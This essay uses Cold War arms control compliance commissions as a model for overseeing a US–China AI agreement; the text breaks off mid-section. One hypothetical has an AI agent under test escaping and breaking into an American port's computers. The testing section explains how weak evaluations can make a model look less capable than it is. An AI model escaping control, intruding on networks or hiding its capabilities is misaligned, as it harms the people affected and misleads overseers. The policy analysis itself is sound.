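# Confidential compliance commissions as a model for a US–China or small-group AI agreement

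## What is a bilateral compliance commission?

A bilateral compliance commission is a standing body in which officials from two states discuss how to carry out an agreement between them and whether each side is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first in 1972, alongside their first agreements limiting nuclear arms. Washington and Moscow created three similar ones between 1987 and 2010. None of the four still meets. They are a precedent for one way the United States and China, or a small group of states, might manage an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) among themselves, with their own officials meeting in private.

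### The problem after signature

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed each superpower almost no defences against the other's long-range missiles. It also banned testing ordinary air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", which roughly means against ballistic missiles. Suppose a US satellite picks up a Soviet air-defence radar operating while a ballistic missile flies past on a test. The radar crew may be practising missile defence, which would break the treaty, or tracking the flight for safety. The signal looks much the same in either case, and only the Soviet side knows which it is.

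Washington has few good ways to respond. The ABM Treaty has no article on courts or arbitration, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. If the US government keeps quiet, the doubt remains and the next odd signal adds to it. A public accusation may be wrong, and even a correct one commits both governments to positions they cannot easily abandon. As a last resort, Article XV allows either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. With a commission, the worried side can first put the question to an official on the other side whose job is to bring back an answer.

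### The four commissions

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), like the ABM Treaty, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). A declassified US paper, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, dates the drafting of its charter to the first weeks of the second round of talks, in November and December 1972. Under that charter, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as much staff as it thought necessary. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and whenever either commissioner asked. It covered three agreements: the ABM Treaty, the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

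The *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* fit on a single page. The commissioners met in private and took turns chairing meetings. They brought whatever advisers and experts they wanted, and could form working groups and write to each other between sessions. The commissioners were serving officials. For example, when the Senate (1979) held a hearing on the commission's work, the US commissioner, Robert Buchheim, appeared for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

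The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the two sides gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, created the Special Verification Commission (SVC). Under the founding article, reprinted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), the parties would meet "if either Party so requests" to resolve questions about compliance and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The commissioners first met in June 1988, within days of the treaty's entry into force, and spent that summer and autumn writing their own rules while inspectors were already carrying out more than 200 inspections. Their most important product was a December 1989 memorandum with six annexes, covering matters such as inspection equipment, notifications, and inspectors' housing and food. No rule obliged the parties to meet every year, and the November 2016 session was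 the first since 2003 (Tabirian, 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*).

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had much fuller procedures, which appear in the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. A party that wanted a session sent the other the questions it wanted to raise, the name of its head representative and a proposed date and place. The other party had 14 days to reply, and the session had to open within 30 days of the date first proposed.

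The parties could use a faster procedure for urgent concerns. The requesting party described the concern and could propose a way to resolve it, such as a visit "with special right of access" to the place where the suspicious activity had occurred. The other party had seven days to reply and could postpone the special session by at most ten days. The session could last no longer than 30 days, and the parties could drop it if they agreed on a visit. The other party had to reply and attend the session, but it could refuse the visit.

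The JCIC began with two members. After the Soviet Union broke up, an October 1992 agreement expanded it to five: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* sets out the agreement.

The last of these commissions was the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) of the 2010 New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. The State Department's fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) names the JCIC and the SVC as the BCC's precedents. It says the BCC had the two tasks of the SVC, and also held an annual discussion of telemetry (the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight) and took up questions about new kinds of strategic weapon and any other issue that either party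 raised. The commission again had to meet at least twice a year, "unless the Parties agree otherwise".

| Commission | Treaty basis | Mandate | Each side's delegation | Sessions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC (1972) | ABM Treaty, Article XIII; linked articles in two other agreements | Consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations; agree on dismantling procedures; consider amendments | Commissioner, deputy, staff, invited experts | At least two a year, and on request | Both sides agree |
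| SVC (1987) | INF Treaty, Article XIII | Resolve compliance questions; agree on measures to improve the treaty | Representative, deputy, advisers, experts | On request | Both sides agree |
| JCIC (1991) | START I, Article XV and a protocol | As for the SVC, in greater procedural detail | Commissioner, deputy, alternates, members, advisers, experts | On request; special sessions for urgent concerns | All parties consent |
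| BCC (2010) | New START, Article XII and Part Six of its Protocol | As for the SVC, plus telemetry and new kinds of weapon | Commissioner and delegation, on rules close to the JCIC's | At least two a year unless the parties agree otherwise, and on request | Both sides agree |

The 2002 Moscow Treaty provided for another, less substantial body, the Bilateral Implementation Commission. The treaty text, as printed by Outlook India, covers the commission in a single sentence, which requires it to meet at least twice a year to implement the treaty.

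### The seven tasks of Article XIII

In Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties gave the SCC seven tasks, lettered (a) to (g). This is the oldest and longest list of duties among these commissions, and most of what the later ones did can be traced to it.

Task (a) was to consider questions about compliance, together with "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Including ambiguous situations let a commissioner raise the radar in the example above without accusing anyone of breaking the treaty. According to an official US narrative of the treaty, each government had raised a number of questions about the other's conduct under the 1972 agreements.

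Under task (b), the parties would provide, "on a voluntary basis", any information that either considered necessary to assure confidence in compliance. A commissioner could therefore ask for a document or an explanation, and the other side could decline without breaching the article. The SCC had no inspectors and had only the information that the two delegations chose to provide.

Much of what they brought came from national technical means, the treaty's term for satellites and other remote methods by which one state watches another without its help. In Article XII, each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. Task (c) was to consider *unintended* interference. For example, a new radio transmitter might drown out a signal that the other side monitors, or a roof built to keep out the weather might hide a launcher from above. The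 drafters had again given the commissioners a way to discuss a problem without treating either side as at fault. Deliberate interference would have been a breach, which fell under task (a).

Under task (d), the commissioners were to consider changes in the strategic situation that had a bearing on the treaty. The wording is broad enough to cover changes that involve no misconduct by either party, such as a new technology or a third country's weapons.

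Task (e) required the parties to "agree upon" procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems, whereas most of the other tasks required them only to "consider" something. Other parts of the treaty depended on this operational work. Article VIII, for example, required any excess or prohibited equipment to be destroyed or dismantled under agreed procedures. A 1974 protocol cut each side from two permitted ABM sites to one, which it could move once to the other permitted location. The parties again left the procedures for dismantling and notification to the SCC.

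Under the last two tasks, the commissioners could consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments (f), and proposals to further limit strategic arms (g). They could not enact these proposals themselves. Amendments had to enter into force the same way as the treaty, which for the US meant going back to the Senate, and separate delegations negotiated the next agreement.

The INF Treaty's negotiators reduced these seven to two, close to (a) and (f). They also changed the verb for compliance questions, which the SCC was to *consider* and the SVC, the JCIC and the BCC were to *resolve*. Despite the stronger verb, the later commissions received no new means of resolving a question that one party preferred to leave open.

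### Consensus, and what the commissions could not do

Neither the SCC's regulations nor the JCIC protocol contains a voting procedure. With two delegations of equal standing and no outside chairman, a vote could not have settled a disagreement. Every decision was an agreement between governments. A BCC agreement of February 2012, published by the Defense Department (2012), has signature lines for the American and Russian commissioners and took effect once signed. In the five-member JCIC, an agreement entered into force only once all the parties had consented to it.

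Either SCC commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's competence, even in the middle of a meeting, and the other could not remove it from the agenda. (The JCIC was stricter about late additions, which needed agreement before that session could take them up.) Closing a question, however, required both sides to agree. A government with something to hide could therefore be made to listen to the evidence against it several times a year, but it could keep disputing that evidence for as long as it liked.

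The commissions therefore could not judge compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the SCC had no power to impose sanctions either. Both functions stayed with the governments, as the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) illustrates. In it, US officials set out a series of formal findings of Russian noncompliance, each with its legal basis. They reached these findings alone, partly on classified evidence, and addressed them to the Senate. The United States also imposed penalties on its own. In 2023 it stopped sending Russia its data and notifications, which it called a lawful countermeasure. The third limit was that no one could compel a party to attend, and one of the US findings is that Russia had refused to convene the BCC.

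An international inspectorate, by contrast, has its own inspectors and can rule on a country's compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, employs inspectors who visit nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries under agreements with each government. They answer to the agency's director general, who reports to a board of 35 member states. The board can vote to find a country in noncompliance over that country's objection and refer it to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2005 and 2006. The IAEA cannot force its way into a building any more than the SCC could, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto any action against the country. But the IAEA can reach a finding that is not simply one rival's word against another's. For this to work, states must admit foreign inspectors who work for neither side and accept that a majority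 of other governments may rule on their conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept those conditions for their strategic weapons. Even when they later agreed to on-site inspections, they sent their own nationals to do them.

### Routine work under New START

Disputes over violations were a small part of what passed between the parties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in the first year of New START, from February 2011, the United States and Russia each carried out 18 inspections on the other's territory, the most the treaty allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, or about five a day. Many of these were routine. For example, each side told the other whenever one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours. The BCC held its first session in April 2011 and had met twice more by the time of the State Department's *New START Treaty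 Implementation Update*.

The commission met only three times, compared with 36 inspections and 1,800 messages, and handled what those routine activities could not resolve. Inspectors could record an ambiguity in their report, and the hosts could add a clarification. If that did not settle the matter, it could go to the commissioners. They also improved the procedures themselves. The State Department's examples from the JCIC include extra procedures for confirming the dimensions of a submarine missile's first stage, notices for rescheduled activities, and permission for diplomats to meet inspectors at the airport. None of these changed what either country could deploy, but without a body to settle them, each could have grown into a dispute about whether the other side was obstructing inspections.

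### The AI terms

An AI agreement would cover less familiar objects than missiles and radars. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. In a training run, many specialised chips process large amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The weights are the finished model in the form of a computer file, so anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Compute is the amount of processing used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A satellite might detect the buildings that house the chips, but it cannot detect the weights or reveal which model the chips are training.

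## What AI agreement would a commission oversee?

Each of the four commissions worked from a treaty with numbered articles, so a commissioner raising a question could cite the article the other side seemed to have broken. The United States and China have no such treaty on AI. By early December 2026 they had a dialogue, a promised channel for reporting serious incidents, a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, and a few understandings known only from American officials' public statements. None of these contains a published duty precise enough for a commission to identify a breach.

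### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the delegations were mismatched because the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risk, while the Chinese saw the talks as one part of stabilising the whole relationship.

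In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until then. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years.

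At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The first session was held in the United States in September. It was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for SI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new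 AI safety* (2026). Both texts give little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. On the same trip, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The next day, back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and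 Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent said on television that same day that the two sides had reached a further understanding, that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. The omission is odd, because the two leaders put their views on nuclear risk into a written declaration with Russia while they were in Shenzhen. The two sides may have failed to agree on wording, or they may not have tried.

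The next session of the dialogue was agreed for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), but there is no confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the unfinished business for Miami concerns tariffs.

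| Understanding | Where it is recorded | What each side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Both governments' written accounts | Nothing beyond affirming the principle |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | White House fact sheet; Chinese foreign ministry statement | Meet again in November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | The same two texts | Set up the channel; no published trigger or deadline |
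| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | A speech by Bessent on 10 November | Nothing yet; Bessent said he "expects" an exchange |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | A television interview with Bessent on 20 November | Unclear |
| Joint guardrails (November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November | Not yet specified |

A commission needs a written duty and some fact that the commissioners can compare with it. Three of the four duties below are based on subjects the two governments have already raised. The fourth, a limit on training compute, comes from outside government.

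### Notifying incidents

The SCC once oversaw a duty of this kind. The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each superpower to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Like the 1971 agreement, an AI clause would have to specify what kind of event counts, how serious it must be and how quickly a party must notify the other.

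Suppose the clause required each government to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed on its territory had broken into networks in the other country. An AI agent being tested by a Chinese company then escapes and breaks into the computers of an American port. The port's engineers trace the intrusion a week later, and China has not notified the United States. The American commissioner can now ask when the Chinese government found out. If the answer is "six days ago", China is in breach. If the answer is that the company never told the government, China has complied with the clause as written, and both sides have learned that the clause needs to cover companies.

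The port's logs can show the intrusion, but only China has the records of when Chinese officials knew about it. If an accident stays inside one country, the other might never learn of it. For incidents that cross the border, a commission could check whether one country sent the other a message, and when.

A notification duty would also help when no one has breached the agreement. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A prompt notice that the system is out of control and that nobody ordered its actions would be useful even if it later turned out to be incomplete.

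### Human control of major military action

In an interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described the military understanding in several ways. His broadest version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover software that picks a route for a supply truck, while the last would cover little besides the order to begin an attack.

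TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has defined a major action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the narrowest reading, a breach would be a major action that began without human approval. The other side would see the attack but could not tell who or what had authorised it, because that information is in the attacker's command records, which no military is likely to show to a rival.

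"Involved" is also a weak term. An officer who approves 200 computer-selected targets in an hour is involved in every decision, with an average of 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A government could therefore comply with the wording of the understanding without preserving most of what it was meant to protect.

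The drafters could avoid some of this difficulty by having the duty cover rules instead of events. The Pentagon already has a public directive requiring that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An agreement could oblige each side to keep such a rule in force and give the other a copy. A missing or repealed rule would be a breach that a commission could establish from documents. The commission would mostly be unable to establish whether soldiers followed the rule in a particular battle. The Lima statement has the same limitation. It is much clearer about which decision it covers, but the evidence would be even more secret.

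### Testing before release

Bessent said in his 10 November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige anyone to test models. An agreement that did might bar developers from releasing an advanced model until it had been tested for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and require the government to send the other side a certificate before release that the tests took place.

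A release without a prior certificate would be an easy breach to show. Companies announce most releases, so the commissioners could compare the date of the announcement with the date of the certificate. If the certificate came later or never came, that would be nearly enough to establish a breach.

A sham test would be much harder to prove. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails at a hacking task on its own may succeed when it has a code editor, several attempts and good instructions. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could leave those out and still truthfully report that the test took place. To judge the test's quality, the commissioners would need an agreed method and at least some of the results. Those results might include details that neither government wants the other to have.

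The word "release" is also unclear. It might mean publishing the weights, selling access to the public, or supplying a few customers, and it would probably not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected the first dialogue to start with a more basic question, "what defines a frontier AI model". Without that definition, the parties can't determine which releases need a certificate.

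### A limit on training compute

The most developed proposal for a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI systems far more capable than humans. Its draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

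A limit of this kind gives the commissioners a number to work with, much as New START's 1,550 warheads did, and they could estimate it in two ways. The first uses the hardware:

compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can currently buy under US licence, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a thousand H200s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and ten thousand would take about three days.

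The second estimate is based on the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (fragment of text) the model processes. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 70 billion by 15 trillion gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about six times MIRI's limit. If a government's chip figures and model figures gave very different totals, the other side would have good reason to ask why.

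The parties could still disagree about how to apply the limit. An H200 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so they would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. A developer could also try to stay under the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by starting from an existing model. MIRI's draft partly addresses the use of existing models by setting a separate, lower limit for further training. But most of these disputes are about counting, and the old commissions were good at resolving those.

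A breach would therefore be easy to define as a run above the limit. It would be harder to detect, because the other side cannot tell a run's size from satellite photographs. A cap would also be harder to agree on politically than the other three duties. Neither government has publicly proposed one, and Trump's objection to rules that "control or stifle" the technology would seem to exclude it.

Incident notification looks like the best place to start. It would require less of the parties than a compute limit and produce better evidence than a promise about military decisions. Requiring a certificate before release is a close second, as long as the parties accept that the commission would mostly check whether a certificate exists.

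### Who has proposed a compliance body?

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement borrow from the IAEA. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. MIRI's draft agreement, which also borrows from the IAEA, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a permanent technical body that would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The SCC could not have done this work because it had no inspectors. MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

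Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and at Brookings lean towards parallel national measures, in which each government regulates its own developers and tells the other what it is doing. These are easier to arrange because neither legislature has to approve a joint text and neither side has to admit inspectors. But they leave a commission with little to enforce, because if Beijing dropped its testing rules, an American official could ask why but Beijing would not have to answer.

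The Tsinghua scholar in *China US launch AI dialogue* is similarly cautious. She calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and communication about incidents.

Very few writers have proposed the SCC model for AI. It falls between the two camps because it needs a joint text, which the parallel approach avoids, but leaves judgement to the two governments rather than to an international inspectorate. Because there is no developed AI proposal to test, the case for the model has to rest largely on the record of the arms control commissions.

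### The objection that it would be only a forum

A sceptic could object that this puts the commission before the agreement, and at present that is correct. Without obligations, the officials can only exchange views, which the September dialogue already does.

The history of US–China naval relations supports the sceptic. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules (for example, a ship could not simulate an attack by aiming its guns at the other side's ships) and required regular reviews of how well both navies had kept them. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Washington and Beijing signed in 1998, set up meetings and working groups on maritime safety but no rules for ships or aircraft. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, officers from both sides held a special meeting under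 the agreement that September. They could discuss the collision, but they had no agreed rule on how close a fighter may fly.

The forum acquired some voluntary rules in 2014, 16 years after it began, when the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe behaviour at sea. The ministries gave the forum's yearly meetings the task of reviewing how the memorandum was working, and later extended it to encounters in the air. A forum can therefore grow into something more useful, but neither government should count on that happening quickly.

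An AI commission could avoid the same problem by starting with one written duty instead of a long treaty. That duty could be to use the incident channel, which both governments have already accepted in published texts. They would still have to define an incident, set a deadline and list what the message must contain. The existing dialogue could draft these terms before the two governments appoint commissioners. The United States and the Soviet Union worked in that order in 1972, signing the ABM Treaty in May and the SCC's charter in December.

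## Why did the commissions meet in private?

The SCC's 1972 charter left open how much outsiders could learn about its meetings. The commissioners settled the question in their regulations of May 1973. Paragraph 8 begins, "The proceedings of the Standing Consultative Commission shall be conducted in private", and bars the commission from publishing them "except with the express consent of both Commissioners".

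The rule bound the commission but not the governments. Sidney Graybeal, Robert Buchheim's predecessor, told senators in a secret hearing that the American side had made this clear when the two sides negotiated the paragraph (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). No commissioner could stop Washington from publishing the results, or even the proceedings, if it thought that was in the national interest.

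Later treaties loosened the rule. Under START I's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the JCIC's work was confidential but documents recording its results were public, unless the commission agreed otherwise in either case. Neither party could therefore keep a signed record of results secret on its own. Article VII of New START required the parties to consult in the BCC about releasing data they had received from each other, although each could publish figures on its own forces. *Where is the New START data* (2011) notes that the exchanged data went down to the number of warheads on each deployed missile.

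### The case for privacy

Buchheim told the senators that privacy had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct" by international standards. He said the word "cheating" came up in SCC meetings, and that Soviet officials would put up with being spoken to in almost any way in private. They reacted badly to the same word in public, as he thought most governments would.

Privacy also let a government change its behaviour without admitting wrongdoing. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar of a Soviet air-defence system, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which could have been either practice for missile defence or a safety measure during tests. When the Americans raised it in the SCC, the Soviet side denied having tested any air-defence radar "in an ABM mode" and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety. The activity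 stopped a short time later. If Washington had already announced a violation, stopping would have looked like a confession, and Moscow would have had a reason to continue.

The third argument is that privacy protects intelligence sources. A government that accuses another in public soon has to show its evidence, which may reveal what its satellites and listening posts can detect. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had kept the United States from raising a question. But privacy could hide American methods only from third parties, since the Soviet delegation heard every question. To hide them from Moscow too, the Americans had to word their questions carefully, with advice from a senior intelligence officer on the delegation. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out how much American intelligence had missed.

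### The III-X silos

In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design, which American officials called "III-X" silos, at several of its missile sites. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. If the silos were going to hold missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking one of the agreement's central limits.

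The Soviets answered that the silos were launch-control facilities, strengthened against attack, from which crews would command missiles in other silos. Discussions continued through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence agencies checked the explanation, and the new information was consistent with it. The United States closed the question in early 1977 but reserved the right to reopen it.

The silos didn't have to be changed, because there turned out to be no violation to correct. Meeting in private let the US government hold a serious suspicion for two years or more without having to declare the silos either a violation or innocent. The explanation alone would not have settled the matter, but it gave intelligence analysts a specific claim to check. They could check it because a finished silo looks different from above depending on what it is for.

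### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union also complained, about the temporary shelters that American crews put over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based force, to keep the weather off during construction work. Until 1972 the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, when the crews were modernising and strengthening the silos, they used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

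The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require either side to change its current construction practices. Soviet officials said the shelters were concealment and should be removed. The Americans replied that the shelters were there for protection from the weather, which was probably true. But they were almost four times the size of the largest earlier ones, so it was hard to argue that they continued current practice, and they blocked the view of Soviet satellites whatever their purpose. Graybeal thought most of the Soviet complaints were filler, but he called this one legitimate.

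In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while insisting that it had always complied. Moscow said the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. The Americans replied that they didn't have to do anything more. In November 1978, during negotiations for SALT II, the next treaty on offensive missiles, the Soviet side raised the issue again, saying the shelters made it harder to tell single-warhead Minutemen from those with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The two sides then agreed in SALT II that neither would put shelters over its silos if they impeded verification.

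This is better evidence for the face-saving argument, because here a government changed its conduct twice without ever conceding a breach. It is weaker evidence that the commission worked, because the SCC only got the shelters halved. Their removal came in a separate negotiation, where Washington wanted a treaty and had something to gain by giving way.

Neither case shows that total secrecy was necessary. The United States first raised compliance questions at the special session of early 1975, but American publications ran articles beforehand about the Soviet "violations" to be discussed there. Moscow complained about the leaks, and complained again in March 1978 after the US government published a paper on compliance with the 1972 agreements. The talks continued both times, and by July 1979 the State Department had published an account of all the main questions and answers. The officials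 needed to be able to argue in private, but keeping the topics secret seems to have mattered less.

### What outsiders could not judge

Charles Percy, a Republican senator, said that senators who had heard the secret evidence had to "form a judgment and then try to convince our constituents that we are convinced". He had to contend with a *Reader's Digest* article in which Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused the Soviets of flagrant cheating. Percy said the magazine sold 25 million copies. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably, but the details that would have shown this were classified. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat, said the public was more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody specifically answered than a general assurance that all was well.

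Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson had written in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets were late in scrapping old missile launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and had lied about it. Graybeal agreed that they had broken a four-month deadline for dismantling, and called it the only clear violation he knew of. The Soviets had admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it, and promised to catch up by 1 June 1976. According to the State Department's published account, they did. Anderson, citing US intelligence, said the launchers were still not scrapped until October. A reader in 1979 could not have worked out who was right, because the released transcript marks several of the officials' answers "[Deleted]" and the dismantling procedures were secret at Moscow's request.

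Congress was better informed. Six committees received a record of every understanding reached in the SCC, but not the minutes of the Washington group that weighed each suspicion and advised the president whether to raise it. John Glenn worried about the suspicions that were never raised. He said an administration that had spent so much effort selling SALT II to the country would hardly want to report major violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved suspicion would damage the treaty more than an awkward question in Geneva. Graybeal may have been right about the incentive, but the committees had no way to check whether suspicions were being dropped.

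### Public accusation after 1984

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with advisers who thought the whole process had failed. An earlier critique, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, had argued that Soviet camouflage and questionable compliance since 1972 cast doubt on the idea of good faith in SALT. Officials in the new administration also complained that American concerns went into the SCC and nothing came out. In a study sent to Reagan in late 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger compared the commission to a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the administration heavily downplayed the SCC throughout Reagan's first term, and press reports of cheating charges left the commission less room for useful discussion.

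In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance and released its main findings. One finding concerned a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Within days Moscow published its own list of American violations. Reports to Congress on noncompliance have continued since.

Defenders of the SCC pointed to its results. Buchheim had told the Senate that in every case either the Soviet practice in question had stopped or new information had removed the concern. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity in SALT II and continue nearly all of its concealment, but it still judged the commission a valuable forum for resolving compliance issues. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had a related concern about disclosure. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it concluded in 1988 that negotiators would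 be less candid and would start posturing if senators routinely read the records of treaty negotiations.

Some of this dispute was about enforcement more than privacy. Paragraph 8 did not prevent Washington from publishing its findings, and it had done so in 1978 and 1979. The critics were right that the SCC had no deadline for answers and that outsiders could not tell a stalled complaint from one that was making progress. Publication let outsiders see the difference. It did not make the Soviet Union answer any sooner, though Moscow did eventually concede the Krasnoyarsk charge. Publication also made complaints harder for a government to drop. In the private sessions, by contrast, the Soviets tended to match each American question with one of their own, and once asked about 177 obsolete US launch sites, some of which the government had already sold. The Americans supplied information and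 photographs, and the discussion lapsed.

Graybeal had already suggested a compromise in 1979. He wanted discussions to stay private while an issue was under consideration, but thought that whether to make the results public deserved "a second look."

### Disclosure options for an AI commission

Suppose again that a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American port's computers, and the American commissioner asks when Beijing found out. The agreement could handle what happens next in several ways.

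If the commission were fully private, outsiders would learn about when and where it met, which is about all the press usually learned from the SCC. Full privacy would make it easiest for the Chinese commissioner to say that an official had held back the report for six days. It would also recreate Muskie's problem, because the port's customers and members of Congress would hear many specific accusations without a specific answer.

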